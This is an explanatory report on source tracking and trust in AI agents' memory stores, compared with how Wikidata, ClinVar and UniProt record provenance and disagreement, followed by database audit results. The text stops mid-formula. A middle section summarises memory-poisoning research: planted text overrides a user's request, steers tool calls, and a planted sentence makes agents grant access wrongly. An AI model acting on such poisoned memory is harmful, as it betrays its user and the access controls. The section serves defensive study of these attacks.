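# Source tracking and trust in AI agents' knowledge stores: what curated databases and experiments show

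## What an agent's knowledge store is and why its sources matter

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in many steps, running searches, calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next action. The model keeps nothing between sessions, so whatever the agent worked out is lost unless another part of the program saves it. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) explains that when ChatGPT "remembers" that a user is vegetarian, a system outside the model has saved a line of text and inserts it into each new conversation.

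Such lines accumulate in the agent's *knowledge store*, the lasting collection of claims, notes or documents that the agent writes to and retrieves from across sessions. A *claim* is one stored assertion that can be true or false. Stores can help a great deal. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of memory designs, cites a benchmark of linked tasks spread over several sessions. Agents with an active memory completed over 80% of the tasks, while agents with only a long input window completed roughly 45%. Companies, including Salesforce, have begun to sell stores that many agents share. *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory* (Dotson, 2026) reported on Salesforce's version in December.

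Errors persist in a knowledge store, and curators of large databases have dealt with that problem for longer than agent builders have. Wikidata is a free database of general facts maintained by volunteers and programs. UniProt covers proteins, and ClinVar, an archive run by the US National Institutes of Health, collects judgements on whether genetic variants cause disease. Curators of all three have had to record where claims came from and handle claims that are disputed or outdated. How well their methods suit an agent depends on how the agent's store works.

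### How text gets in and out

Du describes the store as a loop of writing, managing and reading, and puts it in two lines:

$$a_t = \pi(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step *t* the agent receives an input *x*, reads the relevant part *R* of its memory *M*, and chooses an action *a* in light of its goals *g*. An update *U* then revises the memory using the input, the action, the feedback *o* from the environment and any reward *r*. The agent's memory influences its actions, which in turn influence what it stores next, so one bad write can affect many later steps.

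A *channel* is the route by which text reaches the store. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists user input, retrieved documents, observations of the environment, tool outputs, feedback, the agent's own reflections and messages from other agents as channels. MPBench, a set of attack tests, covers four write channels. Some stores keep the incoming text word for word, while others use a language model to extract short "facts" from it and may rewrite those facts later. Bronsdon, whose newsletter is sponsored by a memory vendor, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both released background processes in 2026 that revise an agent's memories between sessions.

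Rewriting saves space but loses detail. Du gives the example of an agent that condenses a week of conversations through three rounds of summary. An instruction from the first day, never to call the production database directly, may survive the first round but be lost by the third because it came up only once.

The default way to find text again is *similarity search*. A neural network turns each stored passage into a long list of numbers, its embedding, in such a way that passages on the same subject in similar words get similar lists. The agent's query goes through the same network, and the search returns the few passages whose lists lie closest to it. A common measure of closeness treats the two lists as arrows *q* and *d* and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

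$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert d \rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the arrows point the same way and near 0 when the passages have little in common. Suppose the query is "axios default timeout". Axios is a JavaScript library for sending requests over the web, and a timeout is how long a program waits for a reply before giving up. The passages "axios has no default timeout" and "axios times out after two minutes by default" will both score high because they share the query's subject and most of its words. The score doesn't depend on which passage is true, who wrote it or when.

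Some stores rely on the model's judgement instead of cosine similarity to choose what to read. Claude Code, a programming agent, keeps the notes it writes for itself in plain text files. According to Anthropic's documentation, each session starts by loading the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever limit comes first, and the agent opens individual notes when it needs them. The model chooses notes from one-line descriptions, but it still has only the stored wording to judge by, unless the note also records its source.

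Such a record is the note's *provenance*, meaning where a claim came from and what has happened to it since. Products differ widely in how much of it they keep. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) compares several products and lists Supermemory as keeping the passage behind each memory and Memobase as deleting its sources. Claude Code marks each note with its type (user, feedback, project or reference) and the time it was written. Anthropic's description of these fields doesn't include one for the source.

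### Why agents read informal sources

An *informal source* is text that its author published without editorial review, such as a forum post, a comment, a blog or a chat message. Agents use such text, as programmers do, because it holds practical knowledge that manuals leave out. In September 2019, the user Arr Raj asked on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, what the default timeout in axios was, after failing to find it in the official documentation. Arr Raj's program was timing out after two minutes. Another user, ChrisG, found the default in the project's README file and also explained the two-minute timeout, which no page about axios alone would have done.

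*The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) describes the site as a vast stock of code snippets with explanations in ordinary language, and notes that experienced developers reuse them too. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of agents that repair software, found that these agents have moved from searching only the code to combining several kinds of source, though they still use the code most consistently.

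Informal sources differ in how much detail they give for checking a claim. *What Software Engineering Looks Like to AI Agents?* (2026) compared posts on GitHub, where developers host code and report faults, with posts on MoltBook, a forum for AI agents. Among posts about debugging and errors, the GitHub ones were longer (a median of 156 words against 105), and 48% contained blocks of code, far more than on MoltBook. GitHub posts also gave software versions, error states and steps to reproduce a fault more often, while MoltBook posts tended to present advice as generally applicable. These details matter in a knowledge store because a version number lets a later reader see whether a claim still applies, and a reproduction step lets an agent test it.

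### Three questions inside "trust"

The word "trust" is used for three different questions about a stored claim: where it came from, whether the source contains it, and whether it is true. Answering one does not answer the others.

Origin is the easiest for a program to handle because the program can log it. Many security designs therefore assign *trust tiers*, levels of trust based on an item's channel or source, not its wording. *MemLineage* (2026) uses three tiers: trusted for user prompts, semi-trusted for the outputs of sandboxed or audited tools, and external for web pages, outside documents and messages from agents beyond the operator's control. *MemLineage* acknowledges that a cryptographic signature can establish that a text came from a particular tool, but an attacker may still have controlled what the tool read.

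Checking whether a source contains a claim requires comparing the two texts. Wang and colleagues class an agent's own citations as the weakest kind of provenance record, because the cited passage may not support the sentence it accompanies. They also distinguish support from influence. A false note can cause an action without supporting it, so a record of the agent reading a page before acting is not enough to establish that the page justified the action.

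To establish whether a claim is true, an agent has to check it against the world by running the code, asking the person concerned, or finding another source that did not copy from the first. The result can contradict the source's reputation, since an official manual can be wrong and an anonymous post can be right.

### One timeout, four errors

The Stack Overflow exchange about axios is short enough to illustrate the four ways a sourced claim can go wrong. It contains two facts. Axios sets no timeout by default (the value is 0). The two-minute cut-off most likely came from the server, which ran on Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser.

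Suppose an agent reads the thread and stores "axios times out after two minutes by default", with a link to the thread. This is a *support error*, meaning that the cited source does not support the claim. The two-minute figure in the thread is for a different program. Timeout settings are easy to mix up. Within a few paragraphs, a guide by AppSignal (2023) describes two separate limits that are both called timeouts, one on a single response and one on how long a connection may stay idle.

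If someone had wrongly replied in the thread that axios itself gives up after two minutes, an agent that copied the reply accurately and linked to it would have read it correctly but stored a false claim. This is a *source error*. The agent could find it by running axios against a slow server, but not by rereading the reply.

A *wrong citation* is a link to the wrong source. For example, the agent stores "axios has no default timeout", which is true and supported by the thread, but links it to the Node.js page on server timeouts, which ChrisG also cited. Anyone who opens only that page will see the same mismatch as in a support error, but the fix is to replace the link rather than the claim. An auditor who does not look for the right source cannot tell the two errors apart, and may count a true claim as false.

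Finally, the agent stores "Node.js servers cut off a request after two minutes". That was right when ChrisG wrote on 18 September 2019. Five weeks later the project removed the default, according to Node.js' release note *2019-10-22, Version 13.0.0 (Current)* (2019), and AppSignal's guide gives the newer value of 0. The stored sentence became an *outdated claim* although nobody had changed it. It would have stayed true if the agent had included "in Node.js 12".

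Official documentation also goes out of date. The *req.setTimeout()* page for Sails.js, a framework built on Node.js, gives the two-minute default without a version number. An agent that always preferred manuals to forums would have been wrong here.

The date on an entry is a limited guide to whether its content is current, because it may record only when the entry was written. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that, of the obsolete answers it examined, 58.4% were probably already obsolete when posted and only 20.5% were ever updated. Answers about Node.js were among those more likely to become obsolete. Similarly, a Claude Code note written yesterday from a 2019 post is time-stamped with yesterday's date.

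Outdated claims can make a store worse than none. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a stream of tasks in which the right choice of tool reversed partway through. After the reversal, a memory that kept everything active succeeded on 21.0% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for no memory. A memory that overwrote an entry only after a new success also scored 21.0%. The paper's own system reached 95.0%. It files each claim under a key for its subject and, when new evidence under that key keeps contradicting the claim, moves it to an archive that ordinary retrieval skips.

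The loss depends on two probabilities: ξ, that retrieval returns the stale value, and η, that the agent then follows it. Keeping the stale value adds at least ξη to the error rate. If *b* is the benefit from the stored information that is still current, memory does net harm once ξη > *b*. Zhou and colleagues ran these tests with fixed programs in place of a language model, so the percentages describe the memory rules, not how often a real agent follows a stale note.

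The remedy also assumes that the system can tell when two claims are about the same thing, which was easy in a simulation with tidy keys. Deployed stores still fall short of this. None of the memory systems Wang and colleagues reviewed fully supported handling conflicts between claims.

### False claims, instructions and poisoning

An agent's knowledge store can contain false claims as well as instructions. "Axios times out after two minutes" is a claim, and evidence can refute it. "Always switch off certificate checks before sending a request" is an instruction, which is neither true nor false, so what matters is whether its author had the authority to give it. A filter that looks for commands will miss false claims, and fact-checking can't determine whether a command is legitimate.

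Knowledge stores rarely separate facts from instructions. Claude Code's notes include the user's corrections alongside facts about the project, and the model receives both as text to consider, not as enforced settings. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, point out that a fact and a reusable procedure can both be stored as text. They cite research on attacks in which a retrieved memory overrode the user's explicit request and determined which tools the agent called. Provenance provides a lead for checking a claim and determines whether an instruction has authority.

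Wrong text can enter a store by accident or through *poisoning*, the placing of false or harmful text where an agent will store or retrieve it. All four errors in the timeout example can happen without anyone meaning harm, and the resulting records may look the same as poisoned ones. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested this with mem0 and LangMem, two products that extract facts from conversations. In each session, someone mentioned early on that a user named Alice was an administrator, but by the time of the test she had the lower status of viewer. When the session included the correction, both products recorded it, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 access requests. When the change happened out of the agent's sight, both stored a flat statement that Alice had been promoted, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. No attack was involved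 in these errors, but one planted sentence about a promotion produced the same kind of record in mem0.

Honest errors and attacks nonetheless need different defences. Kwon recommends that stores keep the tentative wording of the original remark, since the agents he tested mostly discounted hedged claims. This deals with honest error but doesn't stop an attacker, who can write a confident lie. An attacker can also word the lie to match later search queries, whereas an honest mistake isn't written to be retrieved. Even a good rule about sources fails if a summary drops an item's origin or makes it look more trustworthy, which *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) treats as a form of laundering.

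### What each kind of evidence can show

Evidence on these problems comes from database curation and AI research, and different kinds of evidence show different things. Written rules, such as a database's policy on references, show what curators have agreed to do. To find out whether they do it, an auditor checks a sample of records against their sources and counts the errors. The error rate applies to that sample and that definition of an error, so an audit that checks only whether sources support claims will miss every error in the sources themselves. Long-run records follow the same entries for years and show the time until a correction, but seldom the reason for it.

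Researchers use models to calculate or simulate how an error would spread or persist, given assumptions about copying and correction. The drift test by Zhou and colleagues is one such simulation, and its 95% figure applies to that simulation. Field measurements are counts of what happens in systems that people actually use. They come closest to showing how common a problem is, but causes are hard to isolate because many things vary at once.

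Experiments isolate causes by changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed. In Kwon's comparison, a missing correction was enough to turn a safe agent into an unsafe one. The comparison doesn't measure how often this happens in practice, because Kwon built the four sessions in each condition by hand, and he describes his rates as exact descriptions of constructed scenarios. Proofs cover every case that meets their assumptions, including cases that no tester thought of. The inequality ξη > *b* holds for any agent that fits its underlying model, in which each key has exactly one current value, but the values of ξ, η and *b* still have to be measured.

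## How curated knowledge bases record sources and disagreement

Wikidata, ClinVar and UniProt all record where a claim came from, but they differ in who decides which claim to believe. Wikidata's volunteers agree on the best value. In ClinVar, laboratories and expert panels submit their judgements and a fixed rule combines them, so ClinVar's staff don't judge the claims themselves. UniProt's curators read papers for a small share of its entries, and programs fill in the rest.

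### How Wikidata builds a claim

Wikidata stores a claim as a *statement*, which joins an item (the thing described), a property and a value. *Assessing the Quality of Sources in Wikidata Across Languages* (Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues, 2021) uses the painter Diego Velázquez as an example. In the statement that records his birth, the item is Velázquez (Q297), the property is "date of birth" (P569) and the value is the date. An editor can attach *qualifiers*, which limit or explain the value. Wikidata's *Verifiability*, still a proposed policy in 2021, gives examples such as one population figure "as of 2011" and another marked as an estimate.

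A statement also links to its *references*, the sources meant to support it. In the underlying data, each reference is a node with its own identifier, and several statements can share one. For example, Velázquez's dates of birth and death link to the same node, which points to the Spanish Biographical Dictionary. The links run in both directions, so an editor who finds a mistake in a reference can see which statements depend on it.

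The contents of the node depend on the kind of source. Under Wikidata's *Help:Sources*, editors citing a web page should record its address, title and language, its date of publication (or of retrieval, if the page is undated), and the address and date of an archived copy. They can also add the exact words that support the claim. Editors citing a book have to name a particular edition. These details let a later reader find the text the editor saw, even if the page has moved. Only 60% of the references that Amaral and colleagues counted had a direct web address. The rest identified the source indirectly, for example by a catalogue number.

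Editors should also cite the original source, not a copy. Programs have imported many values from Wikipedia and marked them "imported from", but Wikidata does not count such a statement as sourced. The editor should instead cite the source given in the Wikipedia article. If a database only indexes journal articles, the editor should cite the article.

### When a statement needs a reference

Most statements need a reference, and the person who adds, changes or restores one has to supply it. There are three exceptions:

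- *Undisputed common knowledge.* Nobody has to find a source for the statement that Earth is a terrestrial planet.
- *A value that leads directly to the evidence.* The German National Library's catalogue number for a Harry Potter book links to the library's own page, where anyone can check it.
- *An item that is its own source.* The *Hunger Games* books name Suzanne Collins as their author, so a reference to the books would add nothing.

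The common-knowledge exception no longer applies once someone disputes the value. The other two exceptions don't depend on agreement, because the reader can check the statement without a separate reference.

The source must also suit the statement. Wikidata's proposed policy accepts books, journals, news reports and legislation, along with pages that an organisation has clearly published itself. It advises against web pages by unknown authors. A personal blog is acceptable for statements about its author, provided they aren't self-serving. By these standards, the axios project's README would probably qualify as a source for axios's default timeout, while ChrisG's Stack Overflow answer would not, although both gave the right value.

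### Conflicting values and ranks

Wikidata lets editors enter conflicting values for the same property if each has a source. The proposed policy calls Wikidata a "secondary knowledge base" because it records what a particular source, such as *The World Factbook*, gives as Germany's population, without asserting the figure itself. Statements that give different figures can therefore both be accurate if they report their sources correctly. Amaral and colleagues add a practical reason for allowing both values, which is that it removes some of the cause of disputes like those on Wikipedia, where editors who disagree sometimes keep undoing each other's changes. Editors then debate whether a source is relevant and reliable instead of whether the claim is true.

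That still leaves the user with two values. Editors therefore give each statement one of three *ranks*, which Wikidata's *Help:Ranking* defines as follows:

- *Normal* is the default and implies no judgement of accuracy.
- *Preferred* marks the most current value, or the one that best represents the consensus.
- *Deprecated* marks a value that is known to be wrong, including one that people once believed but that was never true.

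An ordinary query returns the preferred values if there are any, and otherwise the normal ones. It returns deprecated values only if the user asks for them. Suppose a school's item has a student count from 2012 and another from 2021. If the 2021 count is preferred, the query returns only that count. If both have normal rank, it returns both.

Wikidata's query service keeps two versions of the data. The full version contains every statement with its rank, dates and sources, while the short version contains only the best-ranked values, without qualifiers or references. A program that uses the short version gets a number without its date or source, even if an editor recorded both, so a user who finds two different counts may not be able to tell which is newer.

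A value's reference records where it came from, and its rank records whether the community thinks people should use it. Ranks are supposed to express consensus, so an editor who disagrees with one should raise the matter on the item's discussion page instead of changing the rank on their own. Editors can also use a qualifier called "statement disputed by" to name the person or body that rejects a value.

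Deprecated statements also need a source showing that someone published the claim, whether or not it was right. For example, the idea that the Earth is the centre of the cosmos can be recorded as a deprecated statement because historical texts support it. Keeping the error on record preserves the history of the idea and helps keep other editors from adding the value again. If it were simply deleted, someone who read the same faulty source could put it back.

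Editors leave a value that was once true at normal rank. For a former mayor, they add start and end dates to the statement, and they give the current mayor preferred rank. If they deprecated former mayors, anyone looking up who was mayor in 1990 would have to search among the errors.

Under these rules, each of the four errors in the axios example needs a different repair. If a published source wrongly gives axios a two-minute default, an editor can keep the claim but mark it as deprecated. If neither the cited thread nor any other source contains the claim, the editor should remove it, because even a deprecated claim needs a source. If only the citation is wrong, the editor should replace the reference and keep the value. The claim about the two-minute limit in Node.js needs an end date of October 2019, when the project removed the limit.

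### Wikipedia's rules and its graded list of sources

Wikidata's proposed policy refers editors to Wikipedia for guidance on doubtful and self-published sources. Wikipedia's central rule is *verifiability*, which means readers must be able to check that a reliable source has published the material. An editor's own knowledge is not enough, even if it is correct.

According to Wikipedia's *Must I add a citation?*, the rule requires a footnote only for quotations, extraordinary claims, negative statements about living people, and anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. Wikidata, by contrast, requires a reference for every statement unless an exception applies. Wikipedia editors handle disagreement in prose, attributing the competing views and giving them space according to their weight in reliable sources, so there are no separate records for a program to rank.

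Editors used to argue repeatedly over whether the same newspapers and websites were reliable. They now record the outcomes in a list of "perennial sources", which has five main grades:

| Grade | What it means for an editor |
|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Usually acceptable in its area of expertise |
| No consensus | Editors disagree, or the answer depends on the circumstances |
| Generally unreliable | Avoid outside special cases, such as the source's statements about itself |
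| Deprecated | Editors have agreed to a general ban on citing it, with few exceptions |
| Blacklisted | Software blocks links to the site, usually because of spam or abuse |

"Deprecated" applies here to a whole publication, whereas in Wikidata it applies to one claim. The *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, was deprecated in 2017. Stack Overflow is listed as generally unreliable because its users write the content and no editor reviews it.

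The list saves editors from repeating old arguments, but a grade is only a starting point for judging a particular claim, as the correct Stack Overflow answer about axios shows. The grades also reflect the needs of an encyclopedia, whose editors can wait for a better source or leave a detail out, unlike a programmer with a failing program.

### ClinVar's stars and its rule for conflicts

Submitters to ClinVar classify a genetic variant on a scale of five main terms: benign, likely benign, uncertain significance, likely pathogenic and pathogenic (disease-causing). ClinVar keeps each submission as a separate record with the submitter's name and the date. It then calculates one summary for the whole variant and one for each condition that submitters have linked to it.

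ClinVar's staff do not correct classifications. A reader who thinks one is wrong can submit another with evidence, which makes the disagreement visible. The staff do, however, assign classifications to entries from OMIM, a catalogue of genetic disorders that has no explicit classifications. They use keywords in the entry's title, and if it contains none of the listed keywords, they classify the entry as "pathogenic".

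Each record also has a *review status*, shown as zero to four gold stars. ClinVar uses these levels for the summary of an inherited variant:

| Stars | Basis of the classification |
|---|---|
| 4 | A practice guideline |
| 3 | An expert panel |
| 2 | Several submitters who gave their criteria and agree |
| 1 | One submitter who gave criteria, or several who gave criteria and disagree |
| 0 | Submitters who did not meet the documentation requirements, or no classification |

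To earn one star, a submitter must provide the criteria it uses to classify variants, plus either the evidence or a public contact. ClinVar does not review the details of those criteria, so one star means only that readers can inspect the method. Groups must apply for expert panel status, and ClinVar publishes the information in their applications.

The stars are separate from the classification. For example, when several laboratories all classify a variant as uncertain, the record gets two stars because they agree, although nobody knows what the variant does (Sharo, Zou and colleagues, 2023, *ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time*).

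ClinVar calculates the summary from the highest level available. A practice guideline sets the summary if there is one, and otherwise an expert panel does, regardless of what other submitters have reported. If there is neither, ClinVar combines all the one-star submissions. It uses zero-star submissions only when there are no higher-rated ones, so one laboratory that documents its method overrides any number of laboratories that don't. The overridden submissions stay on the page, marked "not contributing".

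ClinVar sorts the classifications from one-star submitters into three groups (pathogenic or risk-increasing, uncertain, and benign) and reports "Conflicting classifications of pathogenicity" if they fall into more than one. It does not take a vote, so a ten-to-one split among laboratories gets the same heading as a one-to-one split. The page also gives the number of submissions for each term, so readers can see how the laboratories split.

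"Pathogenic" and "likely pathogenic" belong to the same group and don't count as conflicting. Before May 2018, they did count as conflicting in the summaries for individual conditions. A new definition can therefore change the number of conflicts even when laboratories haven't changed their views.

ClinVar also does not report a conflict where differences are expected. A mutation in a tumour may predict how well a drug works in one cancer and have a different meaning in another, so a disagreement between two claims means little unless they address the same question. For this kind of clinical classification, ClinVar shows the strongest tier submitters have reported and notes any others.

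Users who need a single answer have to resolve the conflicts themselves. *AutoGVP* (Kim, Naqvi and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that first looks for a majority among the documented submissions. If there isn't one, it takes the most recent, or the most severe if the user chooses that option. In a test on 121 people with a childhood cancer, choosing severity over recency changed the result for one variant from "uncertain" to "likely pathogenic". That is a small difference among hundreds of pathogenic findings, but it could matter to a family with that variant.

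The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen) organises many of the expert panels and works with ClinVar to review conflicts. *ClinGen Curation of ClinVar* counted more than 28,000 variants with medically significant conflicts, many of them due to outdated or inaccurate submissions. A submission can now receive the status "flagged", which ClinGen's *Review Status* ranks below every other level. Flagging is similar to Wikidata's deprecation, since the submission stays on record but doesn't affect the summary when a better submission exists.

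### Evidence codes in UniProt and the Gene Ontology

UniProt's main collection has two sections. Expert curators review the entries in Swiss-Prot, while programs annotate those in TrEMBL. *The PROSITE database for protein families, domains, and sites* reports 573,661 reviewed entries for June 2025. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026), in *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*, counted about 200 million entries in the whole collection in January 2026. UniProt had marked 58.8 million of these for removal to an archive, which keeps their sequences, but ordinary searches no longer find them. All reviewed entries stayed, and they make up only about 0.4% of the collection even after the removals.

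Reviewed (Swiss-Prot) entries summarise both experimental findings and computational predictions that a curator has evaluated (Bateman, Martin and colleagues, 2024, *UniProt*). The "reviewed" label therefore doesn't show what supports a particular claim, and a reader has to check each one. *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration* explains that every piece of information in a record can be traced to a publication, a rule for transferring annotations, or an algorithm.

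*Evidence codes* put this information in a standard form. The Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for what genes and proteins do, attaches a code to each claim that a protein has a certain function. Some of the main ones are:

| Code | How the curator or program reached the claim |
|---|---|
| IDA | A direct experiment on the gene's product |
| ISS | Similarity to the sequence or structure of another gene's product |
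| TAS | An author's statement that the curator can trace to a source |
| NAS | An author's statement with no traceable source |
| IC | The curator's own inference from other annotations |
| ND | A search by the curator that found no data |
| IEA | An automatic method, with no curator checking the individual claim |

An ordinary citation would not show the difference between IDA and TAS. An IDA claim cites a paper that reports the experiment, while a TAS claim cites a paper whose author may be repeating someone else's finding. ND is useful because it distinguishes a protein that a curator has looked into from one that nobody has examined.

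The Gene Ontology's curators warn against reading evidence codes as grades of quality. A badly designed experiment still gets the code IDA (inferred from direct assay), and a careful comparison of sequences can be more reliable. Users can tell from a code what kind of mistake to look for, and they can exclude types of evidence that don't suit their purpose.

The origin of automatic claims matters because one rule can produce thousands of them. UniProt's rules place proteins into families and copy experimental findings about some members to members nobody has studied. Bateman and colleagues report that one update to an automatic system created 9,141 rules, which made nearly 120 million predictions, or about 13,000 per rule. If a rule turns out to be wrong, UniProt can use the recorded origin to find its predictions. Without that record, a reader might take them for thousands of separate findings.

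### One disputed variant in both schemes

The p.Val37Ile variant of the gene GJB2 changes one amino acid in the protein the gene makes. Researchers disagreed about whether it causes hearing loss in people who inherit two altered copies of the gene. In a comment on the ClinVar record *NM_004004.6(GJB2):c.109G>A (p.Val37Ile)*, one laboratory traces the dispute to a 1998 study that listed the variant as harmless after finding it in one of 96 controls. Most later studies linked it to deafness.

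ClinGen's *NM_004004.6(GJB2):c.109G>A (p.Val37Ile)* (2025) records how an expert panel weighed the evidence on this variant. The variant accounts for about 8% of the copies of the gene in East Asian samples. Such a high frequency would normally suggest that it is benign, since a variant that causes a rare disease should itself be rare. But the odds of having two copies of the variant were 20 times higher among patients than in the comparison group, and at least 21 members of affected families had both the variant and hearing loss. The panel also noted that mild hearing loss often goes undiagnosed and that people with the variant may lose about one decibel of hearing a year. Some who seem to hear normally could therefore develop hearing loss later.

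In June 2019 the panel classified the variant as pathogenic. Shen and Oza reported the same conclusion in *Consensus interpretation of the p.Met34Thr and p.Val37Ile variants in GJB2*, but added that the severity varies and that some people with two altered copies don't lose their hearing.

An editor could enter the dispute in Wikidata as two statements, "harmless" with a reference to the 1998 study and "causes hearing loss" with a reference to a later one. While experts disagreed, both would have normal rank, and an ordinary query would return both. After the panel's decision, the editor could mark "causes hearing loss" as preferred and "harmless" as deprecated, with a reason. An end date on the old claim would wrongly imply that the variant was harmless until 2019. An ordinary query would now return only "causes hearing loss", but a reader who opened the full item would still find the rejected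 claim, its source and the reason for the change.

The ClinVar page gives "Pathogenic" with three stars and names the panel. Below that, it lists dozens of laboratory submissions marked as not contributing. If the panel had never ruled, a single "uncertain significance" submission from a laboratory with documented criteria would make the heading read "Conflicting classifications of pathogenicity". Because the panel has ruled, such a submission would not change the heading.

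This protects the summary from weaker submissions, but it can also hide a more precise one. In February 2026 the testing company Labcorp classified the variant as "Pathogenic, low penetrance", meaning that many people with the relevant genes do not develop the condition. The heading omits that warning because the panel's 2019 classification takes precedence, so readers have to open the panel's comments or the individual submissions to find it. In Wikidata, an editor could add the warning as a qualifier, but a short query would not return it.

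ClinGen's own page gives more of the reasoning than a rank or a star can. It lists the three criteria the panel accepted and the five it rejected, and explains each decision. The panel rejected a computer prediction of harm because the variant scored 0.656 and the panel required more than 0.7. The testing company Variantyx counted the same score as evidence of harm. Both classified the variant as "pathogenic", so their disagreement about the evidence is visible only in the comments.

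The comments also show that the submissions are not all independent. Several laboratories cite ClinVar's existing classification of the variant to support their own, and Variantyx formally counted the expert panel's approval as evidence. A laboratory that reviewed the record in 2018 observed that nine others had submitted classifications "without evidence for independent evaluation". Kim and colleagues removed this kind of evidence from their program, following advice that it can lead to double counting. ClinVar's two-star level requires several documented submitters who agree, but they can earn it even if some relied on the others.

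## Audits: how often curated records are wrong

Error rates in published database audits range from under 2% to over 60%. Much of the variation comes from what the auditors counted as an error and whether a curator had read a source for each claim or inferred the claim from a similar record.

### Checking facts against the papers they cite

The most direct audit is to open the cited source and look for the claim. Keseler, Skrzypek and colleagues did this in *Curation accuracy of model organism databases* (2014) for EcoCyc, a database on the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, and the *Candida* Genome Database (CGD), which covers a group of yeasts. Curators with doctorates in biology read papers for both databases and enter facts such as which helper molecule an enzyme needs.

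The checkers came from outside the institution that ran the database they were checking. A program picked a gene at random. The checker then chose up to five facts from the gene's page, opened the paper cited for each one, and recorded whether the paper contained the fact. Of the 633 facts they checked, 10 (1.58%) were in error.

| Database | Facts checked | Errors first reported | Errors after review | Final error rate | 95% confidence interval |
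|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoCyc | 358 | 8 | 5 | 1.40% | 0.28–2.79% |
| CGD | 275 | 13 | 5 | 1.82% | 0.36–3.64% |

The intervals are wide because each rate is based on only five errors. They also overlap almost entirely, so the audit gives no reason to think one database is more accurate than the other.

Review cut the number of errors by more than half, partly because the checkers had made mistakes. In a few cases, the fact was in the paper and the checker had missed it. Another four reported errors were true facts with a wrong or incomplete citation, and a different paper, often one cited on the same page, supported the fact. Keseler and colleagues left these out of the final count because they would not lead a user to a false scientific conclusion. Including them would raise the error rate to 2.2%, the better figure for judging how reliable the citations are. The databases' own curators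 did the review, but the checkers had to approve each change.

Curators made several of the ten remaining errors by misreading papers. One paper described an enzyme's activity in two parts of the cell and, in a different section, identified the protein from one of those parts. The curator did not connect the two passages and recorded the wrong location. Another curator relied on a confusingly worded summary and missed the figure that contradicted it. Some descriptions were on the wrong gene's page.

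Software is unlikely to catch such errors because the entries look normal. EcoCyc has 19 programs that search for problems such as nonexistent enzyme numbers or values outside the possible range, but Keseler and colleagues did not expect such programs to find the errors their checkers found. Users don't report many errors either. EcoCyc received about one report every two months, and CGD received one or two a year.

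The audit did not cover facts that curators had missed or had recorded less precisely than the paper allowed. A fact that matched its cited paper passed, even if later research had overturned it.

### The dispute over protein interactions

Earlier audits checked claims that two proteins bind to each other. In *Comprehensive curation and analysis of global interaction networks in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* (2006), Reguly, Breitkreutz and colleagues rechecked 4,111 of the interactions they had collected from papers on baker's yeast and found errors in about 4%.

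Three years later, Cusick, Yu and colleagues (2009), in *Literature-curated protein interaction datasets*, reported much higher error rates. They reread the papers behind 100 yeast interactions that each had a single supporting paper. They judged 35 interactions wrong, 40 reported but not verified, and 25 well supported. In a sample of 160 human interactions, 45% were wrong, most often because the database listed the wrong species or protein. The rate was only 6% for *Arabidopsis*, a small plant that fewer researchers study and whose genes have more consistent names.

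The databases' curators disputed these figures. Keseler and colleagues report that Salwinski and colleagues corrected significant errors in the analysis and found error rates of 3–9%, depending on the database, with an average of 3.8% (22 of 574). That is close to the earlier yeast result. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Cusick and colleagues had used their results to argue that large laboratory screens could be more reliable than curation, and the reply came from curators of the databases they had criticised.

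Curation is difficult partly because papers often leave out information that curators need. *Curating the innate immunity interactome* (Lynn, Chan and colleagues, 2010) reports that many papers do not make clear whether a protein came from a human or a mouse. Curators sometimes write to the authors to ask, and some authors are not sure themselves. A curator who guesses, even reasonably, records something that is not in the paper. Shared names cause similar problems. Cusick and colleagues describe a paper on a yeast protein called Swc3, which had been confused in the database with a different protein of the same name.

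The error rate also depends on whether the auditor counts claims or citations. Cusick and colleagues examined 188 human interactions that each had at least two supporting papers. They judged 38% of the links between an interaction and a paper to be wrong, but only 8.5% of the interactions had no valid support, because a second paper often supported the claim when the first did not. About 40% of the interactions had fewer than two valid supporting papers.

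The high estimate stayed in use after the dispute. *New insights into protein-protein interaction data lead to increased estimates*, a study of how many protein interactions yeast has, assumed that 35% of claims supported by a single paper were false. It noted that other researchers had challenged the figure and that it might be too high.

### Estimating errors by adding more of them

To check whether claims are true, an auditor needs evidence beyond the cited source. In *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007) tried to get it from statistics, without examining individual claims. They divided the curated claims in the March 2006 release of a Gene Ontology database into two groups by evidence code. One group contained claims that curators had made because a protein's sequence resembled another's (code ISS), and the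 other contained the rest, including claims from experiments.

Proteins with similar sequences often have similar functions, so their records should partly agree. For each protein, the researchers found the similar protein whose record agreed with it best and calculated

$$P = \frac{n_m}{n_a}$$

where $n_a$ is the number of function terms in the similar protein's record and $n_m$ is the number of those that also appear in the first protein's record. Even in a perfect database *P* would be below 1 on average, because similar proteins sometimes do different jobs. Errors lower it further.

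To find out by how much, the researchers replaced a known share of the terms with errors, starting at 2% and going up to 40%, and repeated each step 100 times. The results fitted a straight line, $P = B + mX$, where *X* is the share of added errors, *B* is the agreement before adding any, and *m* is the slope. They then followed the line backwards to *M*, the agreement they would expect in a database without errors:

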